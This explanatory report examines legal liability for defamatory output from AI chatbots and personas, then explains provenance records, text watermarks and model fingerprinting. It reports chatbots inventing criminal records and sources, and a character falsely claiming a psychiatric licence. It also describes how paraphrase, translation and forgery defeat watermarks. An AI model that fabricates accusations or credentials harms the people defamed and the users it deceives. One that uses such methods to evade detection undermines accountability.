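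The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that simply releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent, but the court answered that this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors led the industry.

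Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also notes that it is hard to judge OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size more or less sets that practice. Walters had a good reply to the argument about disclaimers. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes him comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" Saying that doesn't free a gossip from liability. The ruling is best read as a decision about Riehl, who knew better than to believe the chatbot, and most readers of chatbot answers know less than he did.

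Later claimants have avoided several of Walters's mistakes. They have complained to the company first, and some can show lost business.

| Case | False statement alleged | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021 | Settled in August 2025, after four months |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices | Moved to federal court; in July 2025 the company asked to return to state court |
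| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assaults, a criminal record and much else | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | He was serving a life sentence for murder | Part survived in September 2026; amended complaint filed on 14 October |
| Two German publishers v. Google | They were involved in fraudulent schemes | Court held Google liable; Google was challenging the ruling in June 2026 |

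Google relied unsuccessfully on *Walters* in Delaware. Judge Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including on which warnings Riehl saw. Nobody had yet shown which warnings, if any, appeared to people who read about Starbuck. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

James Keene is suing Google for defamation in a federal court in Illinois over the AI Overviews it places above its search results. Keene says he complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error, but that false statements about him kept appearing until late September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he is treated as a limited public figure, so he too needs to prove actual malice. If his account is right, Google can hardly say that nobody there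 knew about the false statements. It could still say that it tried to fix the problem and failed, because the model may produce a similar falsehood in different words even after one answer is corrected.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees, has the strongest evidence of harm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google about a lawsuit that never existed, according to PPC Land. Unlike Riehl, these customers took the statement at face value, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's description of the claim.

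The German publishers have already won a ruling that Google is liable for false claims in an AI Overview. ASIS International (2026) explains that search engines usually have some protection because they send users to pages that other people control, and the court had to decide whether an AI Overview should have the same protection. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

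### A platform whose users invent the characters

Character.AI lets users create a character by writing a name, description and definition, then chat with it or share it with others. Users have made characters that imitate celebrities, therapists and figures from *Game of Thrones*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, became attached to several of these characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

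*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), which did not include a defamation claim, tested who is liable for a persona's words when a user designed the persona and a company's model wrote its lines. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive the characters' words. The court agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but said it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". It wanted the defendants to explain how words from a language model express anything, but they had mainly offered comparisons with video games and social media.

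Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls this plainly wrong. He argues that strung-together words are speech and that the sensible question is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech group, also criticises the court's analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Whether a persona's output is protected speech could matter in defamation cases, because the actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment. A developer whose output wasn't protected might lose the benefit of that rule.

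The court let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in it. She could sue over choices such as the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the defects of a chat app without discussing what it says. He has a point about the mannerisms, which are hard to separate from the words, but a missing age check is a defect whatever the characters write.

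This distinction does little for a defamed business, whose whole complaint is about content. The court's treatment of Google may apply more widely. It let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a defective component, because Google had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that any company that licenses a model could become liable for whatever its licensees build. But the court said that merely making similar technology public would not be enough, so an open-weight developer with no part in the finished persona would be in a better position than Google was.

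No appeal court will rule on any of this. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

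### Does Section 230 cover text that a company's own model wrote?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a U.S. law of 1996, forbids treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The law protects a social network from liability for its users' libels, even after the victim complains. Lawyers disagree about whether it also protects a company when its own model wrote the libel.

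The best argument for protecting developers under Section 230 is that a model only rearranges text other people wrote, on a subject the user chose. Courts have already protected automatic rearrangement of this kind. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search excerpt ran a man's name together with words about child indecency from a different case, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), another appeals court protected star ratings that Yelp had calculated from users' reviews. A developer could argue that a model calculating a new sentence from other people's text isn't creating content any more than Yelp was.

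The best argument against Section 230 protection starts from the words "in part". Somebody else had written every word of the misleading excerpt in *O'Kroley*, but only the chatbots wrote that Starbuck had a criminal record, and he says they made up their sources too. Keene alleges that Google said he had a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't mention one. In such cases the victim has no other provider to sue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

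The argument against protection is stronger for invented facts. Protection seems more plausible when a model accurately repeats a libel from a newspaper, because the newspaper is another provider.

Companies also have a tactical reason to be cautious about invoking Section 230. To use it, a developer must say that the words came from someone else, while the most natural First Amendment defence is that the words are its own. Goldman thinks the defendants in *Garcia* relied on listeners' rights partly to avoid choosing between these positions. The rulings in *Walters*, *Garcia* and *Starbuck* did not decide whether Section 230 applies, and Google didn't raise it in its Delaware motion. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies accountable.

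Section 230 also protects users, and an operator could try to exploit that. Finch's operator might say that the vendor's model provided the false post and the operator only passed it on. The vendor would reply that the operator provided the post through its instructions. If courts accepted both arguments, neither company would count as the post's author. The phrase "in part" is a good reason to reject both, since each company helped create the post.

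### Personas that claim a licence

A persona's false claims about itself can cause harm. *Garcia* included a claim that Character.AI deceived users with characters labelled as psychologists and therapists. The court let the claim proceed because Sewell allegedly believed the characters were real people. It noted that his mother had never alleged he thought the therapists were licensed. Goldman regards such labels as closer to gameplay than to an offer of professional services.

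California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, removes the need for that argument in health care. The state already barred unlicensed people from using titles that imply a health care licence. AB 489 applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles, and forbids wording in the system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce the rules without identifying a patient who was misled. The law doesn't cover a persona that poses as a lawyer or an accountant.

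In May 2026 Pennsylvania used an older law, against the unlicensed practice of medicine, to sue Character.AI's maker. According to the state, a character called Emilie told an investigator that she was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The company's usual defence is that its characters are fictional and that it warns users not to rely on them. Such a warning is persuasive when the character is a dragon queen, but much less so when the character gives a licence number, whose only purpose is to make the user believe the claim. Kentucky had sued the company in January 2026 under consumer protection law, mainly over harm to children.

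These rules hold the companies responsible even if a user invented the doctor. That is sensible, because a company can block personas across its whole service from claiming to hold a licence, and a regulator can't easily pursue thousands of anonymous users.

### When a licensed replica goes off script

Suppose a television chef licenses a replica of her voice to a cookware company, whose chatbot uses it to answer customers. The chatbot tells a customer in her voice that a competitor's pans release poison. The chef never approved the statement and learns of it only when the competitor complains.

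The company is the natural defendant, because the chatbot's words are the company's even though they are in the chef's voice. The company deployed the chatbot to speak to the public for profit, so it faces the same difficulty as Air Canada and would be a strong candidate for a publisher under the English taskforce's test.

The chef's liability depends on what she agreed to. A licence to use her voice lets the company use her property, but doesn't by itself appoint the company to speak on her behalf. She would have given the company actual authority if she had approved the script or told it to attack competitors in her name. Apparent authority could arise if she told her followers that the chatbot gives her views.

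She could also become liable afterwards through ratification, which means adopting an act someone did in her name without authority. American agency law generally requires her to know the material facts when she adopts it. If she learned about the poison claim and reposted the clip with "Couldn't have put it better", she would be ratifying it and also publishing it herself. Continuing to collect her monthly fee without knowing about the clip should not count as ratification.

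Sometimes neither of them should be liable. If a thief copied the voice model and made the statement, the thief is the publisher, although the company might be at fault for poor security. An American competitor could also lose its case and bear the loss itself if nobody was negligent, for instance because the company had tested the chatbot thoroughly and corrected the error at once.

The chef may have a complaint of her own. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that made-up quotations can defame the person who supposedly said them, if they change the meaning of what that person really said. A sentence that makes the chef look like a liar could do similar damage. A well-drafted licence would limit the replica's topics, give her a way to stop it quickly, and require the company to pay any claims that arise from unapproved statements.

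### What this means for the bakery

The post about Holm Street Bakery easily satisfies the first three elements. Nothing on Finch's account shows that a machine wrote the review, so the operator can't rely on the kind of warnings that helped OpenAI. The vendor may well have warned the operator that its model makes mistakes, but the baker's customers never saw it.

If a marketing agency runs Finch, the agency is the best defendant. It can't blame Finch, any more than Air Canada could blame its chatbot. In England the agency probably counts as a publisher, so the baker would mainly have to prove serious financial loss. In the United States the baker is probably a private claimant and needs to show only negligence. Letting an agent accuse named restaurants of poisoning people without anyone checking looks careless, but *Walters* suggests that the baker should have an expert testify about what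 a competent agency would have done.

The rival bakery that hired the agency is liable if it ordered the smear or told the agency to use any means necessary. If the rival paid only for cheerful reviews of its own cakes, the baker has a weaker claim against it. That claim could become stronger if the rival learned the accusation was false and then used it in its own advertising.

The hobbyist who stopped reading in the spring is harder to sue at first. A letter from the baker would help if it quotes the post and explains why the post is false. If the hobbyist reads the letter and leaves the post up, he or she can no longer claim ignorance. The baker should keep a copy, because the Delaware court did not have Starbuck's letters to Google, and the judge had to proceed on what they might have contained.

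The baker has a weak claim against the developer without specific evidence, for example that the developer ignored a known defect or helped build Finch. A general complaint that models invent things failed in *Walters*.

The social network's liability depends most on the country. In the United States, Section 230 would protect it even if it ignored the baker's letter. In England, a website operator can lose its defence if a claimant who can't identify the poster sends a proper notice and the operator doesn't follow a set procedure. The operator must contact the poster, who has to supply a name and address to keep the post up. If nobody answers for Dora Finch, the network has to remove the review to keep its defence, and the baker won't learn who ran the account.

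## What can provenance records and watermarks prove about a persona's content?

The baker's best defendant is whoever runs Dora Finch, but the account shows only an invented name. Software that generates content can leave two kinds of mark that might help identify that person. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing what made and edited it. A watermark is embedded in the content, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Finch's portrait could carry both, but her reviews could carry only a watermark, because plain text pasted into a post can't hold attached data.

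### How a Content Credential works

The main format for provenance records is the Content Credential, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use it. Suppose Finch's operator makes her portrait with a commercial image generator that supports the standard.

1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when it was made and that an AI system made it.
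2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the image at all. The hash goes in as another assertion and ties the record to this one file.
3. It gathers the assertions, by their own hashes, into a single claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to the signer's name, so that anyone can check the signature.
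5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature together and usually embeds them in the file. This package is the Content Credential.

If the operator then crops the portrait in a compatible editing program, the program adds a second credential, signed by the editing company, that lists the uncropped portrait as an "ingredient" and records the crop. Each further edit can add another credential, so a picture assembled from several others can carry a linked record of its source pictures and their edits.

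To check the portrait, a viewer's software recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and looks up the signer in a list of trusted signers. If someone retouched the face after the portrait was signed and didn't update the record, the hashes won't match.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. C2PA says explicitly that its standard does not determine whether the signed statements are true.

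CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the C2PA standard, explains that the signature usually belongs to the vendor of the software or hardware, not the person who made the picture. A credential on Finch's portrait would therefore name the image company rather than whoever typed the prompt. C2PA keeps human identity out of the core standard to protect privacy. The CAWG extension lets people add a verifiable statement of who they are, which a photojournalist might want to do but someone hiding behind an invented restaurant critic presumably wouldn't.

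Devices can also sign false provenance records. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found that it would put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken.

The history may have gaps too. If the operator crops the portrait in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the second program's signer implicitly vouches for a crop it has no record of. Since a credential doesn't normally contain the original ingredient files, a later viewer can't recheck them and has to rely on the editing program's record that they were valid when it added them.

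### What happens when someone uploads the file

Credentials are easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes, and OpenAI also lists uploading and sharing. Credentials can be lost without anyone trying to hide anything, because many social networks convert every picture they receive.

Even when an uploaded file has a credential, the platform may not show the credential to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

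The baker will therefore probably find no credential on Finch's portrait, and can't conclude anything from its absence. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online, where software can find it through a watermark or a file fingerprint. OpenAI puts both a watermark and metadata on its images for a similar reason. It says a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while metadata can hold more information.

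### How to find a watermark in text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a simple text watermark, the green-list method, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

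If the lists contain a share g of the vocabulary as green, ordinary text of T tokens should have about gT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count G lies above that, in units of the normal random variation:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Take a review of 200 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Chance would give 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Unwatermarked text would reach 80 or more only about twice in a million tries, assuming the tokens behave like independent draws. (Repeated phrases violate that assumption, so a careful detector counts each phrase once.)

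Watermark detection is much less reliable for short posts, and a false accusation of food poisoning can easily fit into 50 tokens. At that length, with the same 40 per cent share of green tokens, z falls to about 2.4, which ordinary text reaches more than once in a hundred tries.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so a watermark has no choice to influence. Computer code is often just as predictable.

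A long-running persona gives a detector more text to test. Suppose Finch has posted 300 reviews of 60 tokens each, and only 27 per cent of the tokens are green. No single review would stand out, but z for all 18,000 tokens together is about 6.2. That would be strong evidence that the account regularly used the watermarked model, but it would not show that the model wrote the post about Holm Street Bakery, which the operator might have typed by hand.

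### SynthID and Claude's watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for images, sound, video and text. The text version, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidates according to its ordinary probabilities. SynthID then uses a key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score of 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with new scores until one token remains. A detector with the key recalculates the scores for the finished text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

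The green-list method pushes the model towards certain words at each step, whereas the tournament method can run so that it changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID for its Claude models, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi could recognise the game afterwards. Google tested SynthID on part of its live Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

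Anthropic acknowledges that a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a human wrote the original. A negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key.

If Claude's mark turned up in the post about the bakery, Finch's operator might say that Claude had only polished the English. That would be a foolish defence, because the operator would be admitting to writing the accusation, which the baker is struggling to prove.

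### Could a watermark carry an account number?

The watermarks described so far indicate only whether a text is marked. If the software varies the pattern according to a hidden number, the text can carry that number too. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish about a million accounts, and thirty bits about a billion. A vendor could then read the customer's account number from the published text, even if it had kept no copy of the output.

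A watermark could plausibly carry a number that identifies the customer who generated a text. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu et al., 2025) reports hiding 20 bits in 200-token passages and recovering all 20 correctly 97.6 per cent of the time. In the other 2.4 per cent, a misread bit may produce another customer's account number. A vendor could leave most numbers unassigned so that most errors match no customer, but this would require more bits and longer texts.

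People who study enough watermarked text can sometimes learn to imitate the mark. With a yes-or-no watermark, they could make a human's libel look like the work of a company's model. Forgery would do more harm if the watermark carried account numbers, because forgers might then be able to frame a particular customer. Anthropic has avoided this risk by using a watermark that holds no information about the user, organisation or chat.

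### How well the marks survive

In the green-list method, rewriting a text removes a larger share of the watermark signal than of the tokens, because each token's list depends on the token before it. A surviving token therefore counts only if the one before it also survived. If someone replaces half the tokens in the 200-token review at random, only about a quarter of the signal remains and z drops from 4.9 to about 1.2.

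Han and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found that paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, made SynthID's text watermark significantly harder to detect. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In an earlier study of green lists, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark after people had paraphrased the text, but needed about 800 tokens on average to do so at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

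Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, found that watermarking methods designed to survive translation often failed outside the major languages. Their detector, which translates the text back before testing it, raised the share of watermarked texts caught by about 40 percentage points across 17 languages, at a false positive rate of one per cent.

In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine published audio watermarks against 22 types of distortion, and none survived all of them. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built an attack on image watermarks that needs no access to the detector. It cut the best detection rate among the schemes they tested to 43 per cent.

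These marks are therefore most useful against people who aren't trying to remove them. That still covers many cases, such as a hobbyist who has stopped reading Finch's posts and so isn't paraphrasing them to remove the marks.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, often its developer or vendor. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had a grace period, which ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

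The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on 10 June, contains the working details. Signing it is voluntary. According to Reed Smith, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of that month, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

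Under the Code, pictures, sound and video that people can share online normally need both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata format, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA fits the description. Free-form text needs just a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Bontcheva put that at roughly 150 words, in remarks reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. A provider could therefore comply fully with the Code and leave a short post about a poisoned loaf unmarked.

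Storing fingerprints of outputs, or logging the outputs themselves, could also help connect a text with a customer. The first draft of the Code required these measures "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but the final version makes them optional. Providers that keep such logs must limit them to outputs, give users control over how long they are kept, and delete them once they have served their purpose. Under the Code, none of this amounts to a general commitment to retain prompts. The Code also encourages providers to put their name in the metadata, but does not require it.

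The baker may not be able to run the test directly. Providers may restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results are less reliable than those for images. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview on roughly these terms. The baker could ask a local newspaper to submit the post and download a digitally signed, timestamped result, which would be useful in court. The newspaper might have to try each company's detector in turn, since providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, adds that there are no common benchmarks yet, so the companies largely test their own marks.

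### What this means for finding a person

If the newspaper gets a positive result, the baker knows which company to ask, because each company's watermark has its own key. But the Code doesn't oblige that company to know who received the text. If it kept no log of the call, the baker can't use the watermark to trace the post any further, and the company itself is probably not liable for the post.

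There is a good argument for accepting this limit, because a permanent record of who generated which sentence would cover everyone who uses AI to draft a letter to a doctor, a union or a reporter, and very few of them have libelled anyone. The Code also requires any logging to respect the protection of journalists' sources, which a universal log would put at risk. But accepting the limit harms people like the baker, who may learn that AI wrote the lie without finding out who was using it.

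Other parts of Article 50 come closer to identifying who is behind a persona. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines of 20 July, takes the view that AI agents dealing with people must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Its examples include bots on social networks, so an agent that replies to comments as Dora Finch would have to reveal whom it works for, such as a marketing agency or a rival bakery.

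However, the duty falls on the provider that designs the agent, and it will be hard to enforce against an operator who has told the agent to stay in character. The marking duty covers text, images, sound and video that people are meant to perceive, but excludes source code, messages between machines, and actions such as a click in a browser. If Finch's agent had ordered the two hundred pastries through a web form, the order itself would not have needed a mark.

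A business that uses an AI system has labelling duties of its own. Reed Smith notes that a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count as a "deep fake" under the guidelines, so an agency running Finch would probably have to label her picture. It would also have to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields points out that an agency relying on this exception under the Code must identify the responsible person. The baker would then have the name of someone who could hardly claim that nobody read the post. These labelling duties don't apply to the hobbyist, whose use is purely personal and non-professional.

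### China and California

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible notices and a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must look for this label, tell users when they find it, and add their own name or code. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, as Edwards (2026) notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*. The California act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users.

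| | EU, following the Code | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover text? | Yes, above 200 tokens | Yes | No |
| Must the hidden mark name the provider? | No, only encouraged | Yes, by name or code | Yes, where feasible |
| Must it identify the individual item? | No | Yes, with a reference number | Yes, where feasible, with a unique identifier |
| Must it name the user? | No | No | No |

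California's law would help the baker with Finch's portrait but not with the review. The unique identifier it requires might let a provider find the session that produced the picture, if the provider still has the records. The law's free detection tool must not reveal personal information about the user, so the baker would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to get that information. From January 2027, large platforms in California must stop knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards, so less of it should be lost on upload.

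The mark doesn't include the user's name under any of the three regimes. In China the label can still lead to a person fairly directly, because separate rules from 2023 require providers to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number. If a user asks for output without the visible notice, the provider must also keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. An official who has the provider's name and the reference number can therefore ask the provider, which is likely to have the user's real name on file. The same procedure would also work against an anonymous critic of the government.

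## Can a persona's output be traced to the model that produced it?

A watermark exists only if the company running the model chose to add one. Language models also have habits that nobody planned, in their choice of words, their punctuation and the way they end a paragraph. These differ enough that software can often tell models apart. Researchers call a trait that identifies a model a model fingerprint. (It has nothing to do with the file fingerprints that recognise copies of a picture.)

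How much a fingerprint reveals depends on what the investigator has access to. An investigator who has only Dora Finch's posts must infer the model from their text. If Finch replies to messages, the investigator can ask questions that different models answer differently. Showing that one model is a modified copy of another is a separate task, and the best evidence for it is in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

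### Naming the model from text alone

The standard method is to give the same prompts to several models and train a classifier to predict which model wrote each answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 answers from each for training and 1,000 for testing. Their classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

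Shuffling the words of every answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9 per cent, so much of the signal lay in vocabulary. Accuracy stayed above 91 per cent when another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, and was still 58.1 per cent on one-paragraph summaries. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in an investigation, because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, which an investigator can't do without knowing how the operator altered a post.

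The 97 per cent figure also depends on testing the classifier on text from the same model versions it was trained on. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 method and their own method, ATLAS, on five model families under changed conditions. ATLAS trains a small add-on to one open language model for each family, so that with the Claude add-on, for example, the model predicts Claude's writing well. Given a disputed text, it checks token by token which add-on makes the text most probable. It limits how much any single token can count, so that one odd word can't decide the result.

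| Texts in the test | 2025 method, accuracy (%) | ATLAS, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and model versions as in training | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| New subjects, written under a persona | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Newer versions of the models | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| Both changes | 65.3 | 74.3 |

Vendors replace their models every few months, so a classifier needs constant retraining or its results soon become doubtful.

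How easily a text can be traced also depends on the kind of writing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of eight models had produced a text, a task where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The classifier was right for 95 per cent of answers that argued a point or gave advice, but for only 36 per cent of answers in which the model had rewritten text it was given. If Finch's operator wrote the accusation against Holm Street Bakery by hand and asked a model to polish it, the model would therefore be hard to identify. Short texts are also hard to trace. With 50 words of text that had been fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was between 22 and 27 per cent.

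The newest test uses no classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who had written a text, without giving them web access or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 per cent of those from the other eight labs. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

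Before tracing a post to a model, someone has to establish that an AI wrote it, because a classifier that can only choose among five models will attribute a human's letter to one of them. Desai and colleagues also report good results for detecting AI text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list has the same problem when the true model isn't on it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, and it attributed 82.8 per cent to ChatGPT. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises "winner-takes-all" methods, which always select the most similar candidate. A sensible report to the baker's lawyer would list several candidates and allow for the possibility that none of them is the source.

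### Asking the persona questions

An investigator who can talk to the persona can identify the model more easily, but the answer to "What model are you?" is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models correctly identify themselves, and that some give a competitor's name because they were trained on its outputs. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

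The tool LLMmap sends a model eight questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever its instructions. Some ask who created the model. Others make a harmful request, to see how the model words its refusal, or mix two languages in one sentence. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models. The network identified the correct model version out of 42 in 95.3 per cent of tests, using system prompts that were not in its training data. Accuracy was 81.2 per cent for models that the network had not trained on and for which it had only a stored example of their answers.

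Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, gets similar accuracy from a larger field with one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Models agree on most answers, so the useful ones are the exceptions. A model that answers "petrichor" when most others say "lavender" tends to say it again. For each candidate model, the method adds up a score over all the answers received:

score = sum of log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

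Here n is the number of times the candidate has given that answer, N is the number of its recorded answers to that question, and V is the number of different answers that any model has given, plus one. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Suppose N is 8 and V is 30. If one candidate has said "petrichor" six times and another never has, the fractions are 0.55 and 0.009, so this answer favours the first by about 61 to one. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model among 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing.

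Model equality testing answers a narrower question, which is whether a service runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two have the same token. They then compare the averages:

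distance = agreement within the first set + agreement within the second set − 2 × agreement between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. At a false positive rate of five per cent, the test detected altered versions of a model, such as compressed or watermarked ones, in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. When the test was applied to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 behaved differently from the weights Meta had published.

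Auditors can now run such checks cheaply. Parikh spent $7.20 to question 96 services that host open-weight models, and 92 matched the model advertised. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap and equality testing on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed measurably from the official model. An operator who bought from such a reseller could therefore name the wrong model in court in good faith.

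These methods suit a persona that chats, such as a customer-service bot, but Finch mostly posts. The baker could ask a few questions in the comments but could not get the 250 answers an equality test needs, and the agent might ignore a stranger who keeps asking the same test question. Even good answers would identify only the model that runs Finch today, and the operator may have switched models since the post about the bakery.

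### Showing that one model descends from another

Developers who release a model's weights often want to recognise modified copies. They can insert a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If a company later offers a suspiciously similar model, the developer can send it the prompt. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same reply.

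An intrinsic fingerprint uses properties that the model already has. A common test feeds the same sentences to two models, records the values each computes internally, and measures whether sentences that produce similar values in one model also do so in the other. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) says similarity must stay high after someone modifies the model and must be low for an unrelated model, even one with the same architecture. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares numerical summaries of the models' weights, so it needs no sentences.

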